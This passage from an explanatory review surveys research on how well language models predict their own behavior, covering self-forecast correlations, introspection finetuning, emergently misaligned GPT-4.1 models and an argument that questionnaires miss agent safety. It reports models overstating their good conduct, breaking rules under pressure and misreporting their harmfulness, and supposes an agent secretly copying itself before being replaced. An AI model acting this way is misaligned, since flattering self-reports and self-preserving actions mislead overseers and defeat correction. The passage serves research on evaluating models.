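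The researchers also tried ways of letting a model admit to bad behavior indirectly. In one, borrowed from surveys on sensitive subjects, the model reads a list of actions and says only how many of them it would take. Comparing its counts for lists with and without the harmful action gives an estimate of how often it would take that action, without the model having to admit to it in any single answer. These estimates did not correlate with behavior. When the researchers used slang and reassured the models that models do this all the time, one model made some informative admissions about forbidden tools, but the others did not. If the models are hiding accurate self-knowledge, these methods failed to reveal it.

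*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) compares what models call right with what they say they would do. The researchers gave six models short cases in which someone witnesses a crime. The crimes ranged from minor to critical, and the culprits ranged from strangers to the witness's relatives. For each case, the models answered one of three questions: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, and "Do you report it in that situation?"

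The models said that reporting was right and that they would do it, both more than 90 percent of the time on average, but they expected people to report only about half the time. In one case, where a burglar was the witness's best friend, o3-mini said that reporting him was right because of the harm and the need for justice, but that people wouldn't do it because they would feel torn by loyalty.

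The self-forecasts therefore followed the models' moral judgments rather than their expectations of how people would act. This fits the idea that a model asked what it would do states a rule. It doesn't show that the models were wrong about themselves, because the researchers never gave them a crime to report. An AI system with no friends might well report more crimes than people do. Loyalty is also less relevant to the "you" question as worded, because any tie to the culprit belongs to the witness rather than the model.

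The study also cannot show whether the models' forecasts about people were accurate. Four people judged 80 of the cases, and their judgments correlated with the forecasts, but they judged whether each crime should be reported, not whether witnesses would report it.

### Whether the answers are about the model at all

Blandfort and Pawar's main finding is about discrimination, which the table reports as the average correlation between each set of forecasts and the behavior of the model being predicted.

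| Basis of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Model forecasts itself from a description | +0.04 |
| Model answers the generic-agent question from a description | +0.16 |
| Model forecasts itself after seeing its own record in other situations | +0.19 |
| Outside analyst forecasts the model from the same record | +0.28 |
| Model forecasts itself after seeing the exact test items | +0.24 |
| Model answers the generic-agent question about the same items | +0.28 |
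| Average of other models' forecasts about themselves on those items | +0.35 |
| Average measured behavior of other models | +0.53 |

Models given only a description could hardly predict where they would behave worse. Showing them the exact items helped, but asking about a generic agent with the same items worked just as well. The 0.04 difference in favor of the generic-agent question could easily be due to chance. Even a correlation of 0.28 is only moderate, since a linear fit to the forecasts would explain about 8 percent of the variation in behavior.

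No forecast could have reached 1, because the researchers measured each rate from a limited number of trials. They estimated how well a perfect forecaster would have done. The self-forecasts made with the exact items typically reached 27 percent of that level, and the generic-agent answers reached 36 percent. In the four tests where a model acts over many steps, the exact items included only the opening situation, so the forecaster also had to guess how a long interaction would unfold.

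The outside analyst was another model, Claude Sonnet 4, which was given the model's name and a record of its behavior elsewhere. With the same record, it predicted the model's behavior better than the model did. The analyst might just be better at reading such records, so the researchers also had six models read one another's. They did about equally well with their own record (0.24) and another model's (0.25), so a model's record was as useful to other models as to the model it described.

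The other models' forecasts were even closer, although each model was forecasting its own behavior. Part of that advantage probably comes from averaging, which cancels individual mistakes. A fairer test compares each model's forecasts separately with every model's behavior. In that test, a model's forecasts predicted other models' behavior almost as well as its own, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.27 respectively.

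In one extreme case, Llama-3.3-70B and five other models predicted which subjects Llama would do well in on an exam. The other models' predictions had correlations of between 0.29 and 0.50 with Llama's results, and Llama's own predictions had a correlation of 0.07.

A model can't show self-knowledge if all models behave alike. The researchers estimate that only about 4 percent of the reliably measured variation on exam questions was specific to the model, since the same subjects are hard for all of them. For forbidden airline bookings, the estimate was about 97 percent. The booking test therefore gave models ample room to show self-knowledge, but self-forecasts made with the opening situation in view had a correlation of only 0.11.

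Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn how AI assistants behave from text about them, and use this knowledge when asked about themselves. Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for keeping track of its own habits. When predicting their own behavior, people rely too much on what they know about themselves, such as their intentions, and too little on what others do. The models seem to have little knowledge of themselves to rely on, and to start instead from a general picture of AI assistants and adjust it in their own favor.

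Dunning's advice to start from what others do works well here, as long as someone has measured what they do. The average behavior of other models had the highest correlation in the table and was only 1 point too low on average. But it did not predict a model's behavior in the airline test (correlation −0.09), where the models differed most.

### Larger models

Blandfort and Pawar found little evidence that more capable models predict their own conduct better. They compared larger and smaller models on four tests in which even the best-behaved models varied enough for their forecasts to be scored. When forecasting from descriptions, the larger models scored only 0.02 higher, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17. When given the exact items, the larger models scored 0.36 and the smaller ones 0.32. The data can't rule out a modest advantage for the larger models.

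The next table gives the results for each larger model across all the tests on which the researchers could score it.

| Model | Self, from a description | Self, with exact items | AI in general, with exact items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.04 | +0.26 | +0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with reasoning | −0.06 | +0.35 | +0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.03 | +0.21 | +0.18 |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | +0.12 | +0.35 | +0.46 |
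| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.11 | +0.15 | +0.17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning | +0.09 | +0.28 | +0.27 |

When the models were given the exact items, reasoning improved their forecasts about themselves, but it improved their forecasts about AI in general at least as much. Reasoning seems to have helped the models work out what an AI system would do with a given question, rather than identify their own habits. Claude Sonnet 5 did slightly better when forecasting its own behavior, but a difference of 0.04 to 0.07 over a handful of tests is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

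### Claimed and observed altruism

In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, Andric (2025) tested 24 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models claimed to be 77.5 percent altruistic but made the altruistic choice 65.6 percent of the time. This overestimate of about 12 points looks easy to compare with the human ones.

The first figure comes from a questionnaire in which the models rated their agreement with 15 statements from 1 to 7. Andric rescaled the average, 5.65, linearly so that 1 becomes 0 percent and 7 becomes 100 percent. The second figure comes from 17 scenarios in which the model advised a friend and had to choose between a selfish option and a generous one. For example, a friend with $100 could keep it all or donate it all.

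These two percentages are not on the same scale. One statement is that the model usually encourages users to do a small favor that would greatly help someone else. A model that did so two-thirds of the time could truthfully give that statement a 7, but the formula would count the answer as a claim of 100 percent. To match its 65.6 percent rate of generous choices, the average model would have had to rate its agreement at 4.94, but no one told the models that ratings would be converted this way.

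A habit of agreeing could also produce much of the score. Agreement counts as altruistic for 12 of the 15 statements and as selfish for the other three. A model that answered 6 to every statement would score 70 percent, and one that answered 7 would score 80 percent.

The choices are an imperfect measure of altruism too. In an earlier version with a balanced third option, every model chose that option every time, so the rate depends heavily on removing it. In one scenario, the choice is between swimming out to a drowning stranger and waiting for help, and a caring adviser might tell a friend to wait. Andric acknowledges that recommending a sacrifice to someone else isn't the same as making one.

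Comparisons between models don't depend on the conversion. Grok 4 Fast rated its own altruism at 89 percent but made the generous choice only 56 percent of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated itself at 81 percent and made the generous choice 85 percent of the time. Across all 24 models, self-ratings and choices correlated at 0.36, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.66. The questionnaire may therefore give some indication of which models are more generous, but it can't show that they overestimate themselves by 12 points. To test that, Andric could have asked each model in how many of 100 such scenarios it would choose the generous option. The study also didn't ask about a generic agent, so it can't show whether the models think they are more altruistic than other AI systems.

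Better questionnaire statements may not make models' self-descriptions more accurate. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) introduced 300 statements about things AI models do, such as agreeing too readily or refusing harmless requests. Each model rated every statement 30 times. The models described themselves consistently, but their descriptions matched their behavior on only one trait, wordiness.

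### Promises, arithmetic and code

A model's optimistic forecast of its own conduct can also be nearly right. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), AI agents all said they were strongly committed to following their rules, and were then pressured to break them. In the baseline tests, GLM broke the rules in 6.2 percent of runs, DeepSeek in 5.5 percent and Gemma in 2.9 percent. If we read each commitment as a forecast of perfect compliance, the agents overestimated their compliance by only about 3 to 6 percentage points. But because every agent made the same promise, the promises couldn't be used to predict in which runs the agents would break the rules.

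Models also mispredict their own behavior when their reputation is not at stake. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models whether small changes to a prompt would change their answers. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the correct answer, 623, to an arithmetic problem. After the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini did so in all ten. Both models had predicted that the statement would not change their answer.

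In another example, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 92 percent chance that it would use one of Python's built-in functions to solve a programming problem, but it did so in one of five attempts. It had mentioned the alternative method in its reasoning but dismissed it as less common.

Zeng and colleagues score models against a simple rule based only on how often each outcome occurs, such as "my answer never changes." If a model's answer changes 5 percent of the time, that rule is right 95 percent of the time without any insight. Current models beat such rules only slightly. Some of the error in models' predictions of their own moral behavior may likewise come from ordinary ignorance, as it does when people overestimate their chances of finishing a garden project.

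Models' explanations of decisions they have just made seem to be more useful. According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a model's explanation of one decision helped observers predict its decisions in similar cases. The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 altered cases from health, business and ethics, and the explanations improved predictions by 11 to 37 percent on a normalized scale. A model's own explanations also helped more than those by other models, which suggests that they contained information specific to that model. The explanations could still mislead, as when GPT-5.2 explained one moral decision by saying that it doesn't actively cause harm, but chose the harmful action when the researchers swapped the genders of the people involved.

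## Whether a model can learn what it will do

Blandfort and Pawar found little evidence that language models have information about their own habits, but nobody had trained those models to predict their own behavior. With training, a model can learn to predict some of its own answers, and can do so better than other models trained on the same records of its behavior.

Binder, Chua and colleagues started this line of work in *Looking Inward* (2024). They finetuned several models, meaning they trained finished models further on new examples. Each example asked about a response the model would give. One question asked the model to name the second letter of its response if it had to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the right answer was "u". Other questions asked whether the model's number would be even, or whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of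 two options. The models had to answer without reasoning in writing first.

Training on 30,000 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of task from 32.6 to 49.4 percent. The researchers also trained each model on another model's records.

| Model being predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
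| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama) |

GPT-4o was the more capable model, but it predicted Llama's behavior much less accurately than Llama did. Its accuracy leveled off at about 35 percent, even with more examples.

The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it any description of its new behavior. Where its responses had changed, its predictions matched the new responses 35.4 percent of the time and the old ones 21.7 percent. This suggests that the predictions can't simply have come from a memorized description of its old behavior.

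Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out its response internally and then identifies the second letter. This would explain why the training failed for longer responses. A trained model did no better than guessing the most common answer when asked about the tone of a movie review it would write or the name of the main character in a story it would write.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises an objection to this kind of comparison. Two models with different training may differ in ways that give one an advantage in predicting itself, even if it has no special access to its own workings. Having each model predict the other shows that neither is simply the better forecaster, but it doesn't answer this objection, because a model very similar to Llama might have predicted Llama as well as Llama predicted itself.

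The advantage of predicting oneself also disappeared for the habit closest to moral conduct, changing an answer after a user asks "Are you sure?" Llama predicted whether it would do this correctly 74.5 percent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so both had learned something about Llama from its record.

### Describing a habit learned in training

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to have habits such as writing insecure code or making risky decisions, using examples that never described the habit. The models could still describe their habits afterward, for instance by calling their own code insecure.

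*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) tested whether a model can detect when training has made it harmful. The researchers trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. Such narrow training can make a model harmful in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then tried to reverse the effect by training the models on correct answers or secure code.

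At each stage, they scored the harmfulness of the models' responses to 320 provocative requests and asked the models how harmful they themselves were. Both scores in the table run from 0 to 1 and are averages across the three model sizes. Before any of this training, the models' responses had an average harmfulness score of 0.07.

| Latest training | Harmfulness of responses | Self-rated harmfulness |
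|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across 15 versions of the models, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.79. The first column uses the worst of ten responses to each request, so the difference between the columns doesn't measure the error in a model's self-rating, but the changes are still informative. Correct trivia answers brought the self-ratings most of the way back to normal, while the behavior recovered less than halfway.

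After retraining, the largest model's harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18, which means that harmfulness in the two smaller models fell only from about 0.67 to 0.56 on average. The smaller models' self-ratings dropped as well, so anyone relying on those ratings would have thought the retraining had worked much better on them than it had.

The models may also have rated themselves as harmful without knowing anything about their behavior. A model trained to give wrong answers might call itself evil as one more wrong answer, because "good" seems like the right one. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that the training may have shaped the self-descriptions directly. Asking the same models how harmful AI systems are in general would help test this. If they rated all AI as harmful, their answers about themselves would be much weaker evidence of self-knowledge.

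### A moving target

Blandfort and Pawar finetuned four models on their own records and found that the training changed the behavior the models were learning to predict. They studied the tendency to say yes, which differs widely between models. For example, a model might endorse a statement 70 percent of the time when endorsing it means answering "yes", but only 50 percent of the time when it means answering "no", a gap of 20 points.

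The next table shows how well the models' forecasts of this gap correlated with their behavior on 40 topics left out of the training.

| Model | Before training | After training, with new behavior | After training, with old behavior | Average change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | +0.74 | 27 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.94 | 5 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | +0.95 | 12 points |
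| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | +0.71 | 4 points |

All four models got better at predicting their own behavior. Blandfort and Pawar write that Llama, whose behavior changed most, partly predicted its old behavior. Based on their figures, that description seems to fit Qwen better, since Qwen's predictions matched its old behavior more closely than its new behavior. Llama's predictions matched its new behavior more closely, as GPT-4o's did in Binder's experiment.

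A high correlation can also hide forecasts that are far too high or too low. In an invented example, a model gives in to mistaken users 60 percent of the time, and researchers train it to say so. The training happens to make it firmer, so it now gives in only 35 percent of the time. Its forecast is perfect for the old model and 25 points too high for the new one. The researchers can measure it again and repeat the training:

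| Round | Forecast it learns | Behavior after training | Self-error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 35% | +25 points |
| 2 | 35% | 41% | −6 points |
| 3 | 41% | 40% | +1 point |

The forecast catches up with the behavior here because each round changes the behavior less than the one before. If every round changed it by 25 points, the forecast would always be out of date. Sherman's forecasters shifted their behavior toward their own predictions, but finetuning can shift a model's behavior in any direction.

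The models improved at predicting themselves only in a narrow area. Gemma got better at forecasting how differently it would treat job applicants and others by age, sex or race, with the correlation between forecast and behavior rising from 0 to 0.41. But training also made Gemma more typical, so the correlation between other models' average behavior and Gemma's rose by 0.12. Subtracting that leaves a gain of 0.29 that might be self-knowledge. The same subtraction leaves 0.09 for Llama. Forecasts about giving in to users and answering exam questions didn't improve consistently.

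Blandfort and Pawar also repeated Binder's training, using 30,000 questions about single responses. The models became much better at predicting a single response, but hardly any better at forecasting how often they would behave in a given way.

| Model | Accuracy on single responses | Correlation of self-forecasts with behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46% → 74% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34% → 70% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
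| Gemma-4-31B | 53% → 65% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62% → 71% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

A tentative explanation is that a model works out its response to a question while processing that question, so training only has to teach it to report what it has already worked out. But the model never works out how often it gives in across hundreds of conversations. It can only memorize that rate as a fact, and the rate for one kind of conversation is little help in predicting the rate for another. One way to test this would be to have a model write out its response to each situation before it makes a forecast.

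### When stated preferences predict behavior

Even without special training, a model's stated preferences can sometimes predict what it does. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five leading models compare 72 possible donation recipients, two at a time. In separate conversations, the models advised users, answered questions and carried out tasks.

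When a user asked which of two recipients to give to, the models' advice closely followed their own preferences (rank correlation 0.94 to 0.98). They also refused to give advice more often when they liked the recipients less (0.57 to 0.83).

Preferences had much less influence on how well the models worked. In one test, the models took a reading quiz, and the user would donate the prize money to one of the recipients. Two models answered slightly more accurately for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse and two showed no clear difference. The model with the strongest link between preference and accuracy scored 88.9 percent for its least preferred recipients and 89.5 percent for its most preferred. On longer tasks using tools, preferences made no detectable difference, but the test included only ten recipients per model and could have missed a small effect.

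The success with advice is less surprising than it looks, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I give to?" are nearly the same question. It also may not show self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar criticize studies like this for not checking whether another model's answers would have predicted the behavior equally well. If all five models prefer the same charities, any one model's answers would predict the others' advice.

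Other researchers have found a gap between models' preferences and their behavior. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven models chose between outcomes so consistently that a single ranking for each model and topic predicted 94 percent of further choices, but the study still found a gap between those preferences and what the models did. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to questions to predict their choices in the final round of economic games. The mismatch between answers and choices was most consistent for the model's own payoff.

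The size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers ask. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by choosing between them in pairs. They then compared each ranking with the values the model favored in 3,000 described dilemmas.

- When the models had to choose every time, the match between the rankings varied widely. For one large Llama model, the correlation was about 0.2.
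- When they could also answer "equal" or "depends" about the abstract values, but still had to choose in the dilemmas, the match improved. The same Llama model rose to about 0.7.
- When they could avoid choosing in both parts, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

The second method probably works better because it drops comparisons in which the model has no real preference. The third leaves too few choices in the dilemmas for a reliable ranking. A researcher could therefore report that the same model has accurate knowledge of its values or almost none, depending on which answers it was allowed to give.

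Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting a model's own ranking of values into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This helped a few models but made many others, including all the Claude models, less consistent with their rankings, so reminding a model of its principles isn't a dependable way to make it follow them.

### What a questionnaire can establish

Even the dilemmas in that study only asked models to choose between described actions. A company may want to know how a model will behave as an agent, when software connects it to tools and memory so that it can act for itself. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that questionnaires can't tell us. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

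1. A questionnaire gives a model short descriptions of situations, and researchers use its answers to judge a broad tendency, such as how safe it is.
2. This works only if the answers carry over to the model's behavior as an agent, and from the situations described to the many others it will meet.
3. An agent receives different information, has more actions open to it, gets feedback over many steps, and uses memory and planning that the bare model lacks.
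4. Experiments show that such differences change behavior.
5. Researchers therefore shouldn't infer an agent's safety from a questionnaire unless they have shown that its answers predict what agents do.

They illustrate the third premise with a model that is about to be replaced. A questionnaire would tell the model that it will be retired tomorrow, point out that it could secretly copy itself, and ask whether it would. A real agent would get office messages about lunch, a fire safety policy, an email mentioning an update, and a folder of deployment instructions. Nobody would ask it a moral question, and it would have to work out for itself that it was being replaced and could do something about it.

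The evidence for the fourth premise is mixed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite research in which models refused harmful requests in a chat but often carried them out as agents, which is the relevant kind of difference. Several of their other examples, however, concern ability. One planning method raised a model's success at a number puzzle from about 7 to as much as 74 percent, but that doesn't show that the model would behave worse.

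A questionnaire can also be useful without resembling the situation it predicts. Ticking a box about giving blood is very different from giving it, but people's stated intentions predict their behavior moderately well. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that researchers have often asked models the wrong questions. When the questions and the test were in the same conversation, broad personality scores correlated at no more than 0.07 with risk-taking, honesty and giving in to others, while answers to questions about the specific behavior correlated at between 0.22 and 0.67.

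In separate conversations, some of the link between stated intentions and behavior remained for honesty and bias, which were more stable from one conversation to the next than giving in to others. But the link for bias was negative. In the same-conversation test, the more strongly a model said it intended to avoid stereotypes, the more stereotyped its answers were (a correlation of −0.59). A researcher who knows about this reversal can still use the model's stated intention to predict its behavior, but anyone who took it at face value would be misled.

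Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that their evidence is preliminary and that questionnaires may work for ordinary chat. They propose testing whether a questionnaire detects a dangerous tendency in models already known to have one, in varied situations and with different agent software. The experiment with misaligned GPT-4.1 models is similar to this test. The self-ratings identified the harmful models but missed much of the harm that remained in the smaller ones after retraining, and the researchers measured only what the models wrote, not what they did as agents.

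Blandfort and Pawar's results give some idea of how much worse forecasts are for agents. Even when models saw the exact test material, their self-forecasts correlated with behavior at an average of only 0.14 in the four multi-step tests, compared with 0.31 in the five single-response tests. So the argument's conclusion looks right for now, but better questions could change that.

### Do the human explanations apply to models?

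When people predict their own behavior, they put too little weight on what others usually do. Models have shown a similar pattern in tests, often forecasting a misbehavior rate of zero for themselves but a higher rate for AI in general. The comparison is incomplete because students in the donation experiment also saw what others had given, and still didn't lower their self-forecasts. An equivalent test would show a model how often other models misbehave and check which of its two forecasts it revises.

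People also overlook how the situation affects them, as the students did when they imagined helping with the spilled puzzle pieces. This error has the closest counterpart in models. When models worked from descriptions, their forecasts about AI in general followed changes in the situation slightly better than their forecasts about themselves. The difference largely disappeared when they saw the exact items, so models, unlike people, may only need a fuller description.

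Koehler and Poon's idea that people trust their intentions too much has only a partial counterpart in models. In the GPT-4.1 experiment, the models' stated preferences correlated at 0.90 with how harmful they were, and their self-ratings at 0.79. With only 15 versions, that difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that intentions mislead models. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to ask a model separately what it intends to do and how likely it is to do it, then check whether its forecast follows the intention too closely.

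Another explanation for this error in people is that they know more about themselves than about others. Researchers have tested whether models have the same advantage, and they mostly don't, except on simple facts such as the second letter of a short response.

Teper and colleagues' explanation, that people mispredict cheating because they don't yet feel the guilt or fear, applies to models only by analogy. A model reading about an insistent user is in a different position from one replying to that user, and seeing the user's exact words improves its forecast. But the improvement could come entirely from the extra information, and none of these experiments measured anything in a model that corresponds to physical signs of emotion, such as a faster heartbeat.

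Models' forecasts of their own behavior are flattering in much the same way as people's, but the wish to think well of oneself is an analogy here too. A model may have learned the flattering answer from text, since companies and journalists often describe AI assistants as helpful and honest. It may also have learned the answer in later training, when developers reward responses that people approve of, and "I would never do that" sounds better than "about one time in three". Neither explanation requires the model to have a self-image to protect. Researchers could try to separate the two explanations by asking a model for the same forecasts before and after this later training. If the forecasts were flattering beforehand, the text would be the more likely source. The comparison would be difficult, because a model at that early stage tends to continue a question instead of answering it.
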